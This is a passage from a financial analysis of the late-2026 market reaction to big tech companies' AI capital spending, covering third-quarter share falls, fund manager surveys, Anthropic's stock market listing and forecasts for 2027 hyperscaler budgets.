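The same thing happened on a larger scale in late October, when the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results. Alphabet alone lost $482 billion on 29 October, the largest one-day loss by any American company except Nvidia's in 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Parent Alphabet Bleeds $482B in Single Day*.

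| Company | Planned capex for 2026 | Third-quarter capex | Third-quarter free cash flow | Fall in shares after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | 7% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 13% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | 0.2% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | 6% |

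Shares in companies that had paid for the computing power fell eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra's record scores, so weak models can't explain the sell-off. Microsoft was the only one of these companies with positive free cash flow, and its shares barely moved.

Useful AI may even have weakened Alphabet's position. Its search revenue grew 12%, down from 17% in the previous quarter, even though searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the slowdown to Google's AI-written answers, since people who read them click on fewer links. Alphabet disputes this and mainly cites exchange rates and weakness in retail and media. If Business Standard's explanation is right, a better model could reduce the advertising income that helps pay for the next one.

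The fall spread on 30 October, when companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes the loss partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

None of the four companies responded by cutting its spending plans. Amazon kept its plan at $220 billion, Meta raised the bottom of its range, and Alphabet's finance chief said she still expected capex to "increase significantly in 2027". But low share prices hurt companies more when they need to sell shares. After a fall of 12.6%, Alphabet has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

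### What fund managers expect

In a Bank of America survey of fund managers between 6 and 12 November, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. Only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Those who said companies were investing too much outnumbered those who said they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points.

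The 52% is the share of managers who expect at least one company to cut, not the probability of a cut. A manager who gave each of five hyperscalers an independent 14% chance of cutting would put the chance of at least one cut at 53%. The survey result is therefore compatible with continued growth in total spending.

The managers were more worried about finance than about technology. In *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), 38% said a credit crisis was most likely to start in hyperscalers' bonds, and 30% said private credit. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new capability record during the survey, which evidently didn't reassure them. Yet they weren't preparing for a crash, since only 3% expected a recession and they held very little cash.

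Other banks are more optimistic. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that Morgan Stanley thinks the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk" and that Goldman Sachs expects the S&P 500 to rise 17% in 12 months. Both banks also earn fees from the boom and were lead banks on Anthropic's listing.

### Anthropic's listing and the 2027 budgets

Anthropic's listing tested whether investors had turned against AI as a whole or only against the companies paying for data centres. In October, Reuters reported that some investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. By 18 November, demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell more shares than planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97,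 while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, counting employees' share options.

Investors would still pay for fast revenue growth at a developer. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, that the market might be moving from "compute at any cost" to judging what that compute achieves. He expects Anthropic to do well, so he may be inclined to see a healthy change where others see a loss of confidence. Anthropic's growth also depends on the hyperscalers continuing to build. If lenders stopped financing them, Anthropic would have to pay more for compute or grow more slowly.

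By the start of December, forecasters still expected hyperscalers to spend more in 2027. Moody's forecast implies growth of at least 25% for six companies, and TrendForce expects about 60% for nine. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan project about $1.2 trillion in spending, with a large gap to fill by issuing debt and shares, according to The Capitalist's *AI spending to explodes to $1.2T for Hyperscalers next year*. HSBC expects the hyperscalers' sales to grow faster than their capex, which would ease the strain on cash flow (Asianet Newsable's *Cloud Revenue Expected to Outpace Capex Growth in 2027 Says HSBC Report*).

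Alphabet will give its own 2027 spending figure with its fourth-quarter results. Anthropic won't start pretraining its next base model before January, and training and testing will then take months. The hyperscalers will therefore set their 2027 budgets before anyone knows whether that model disappoints, so a weak generation in 2027 would probably affect spending mostly in 2028.
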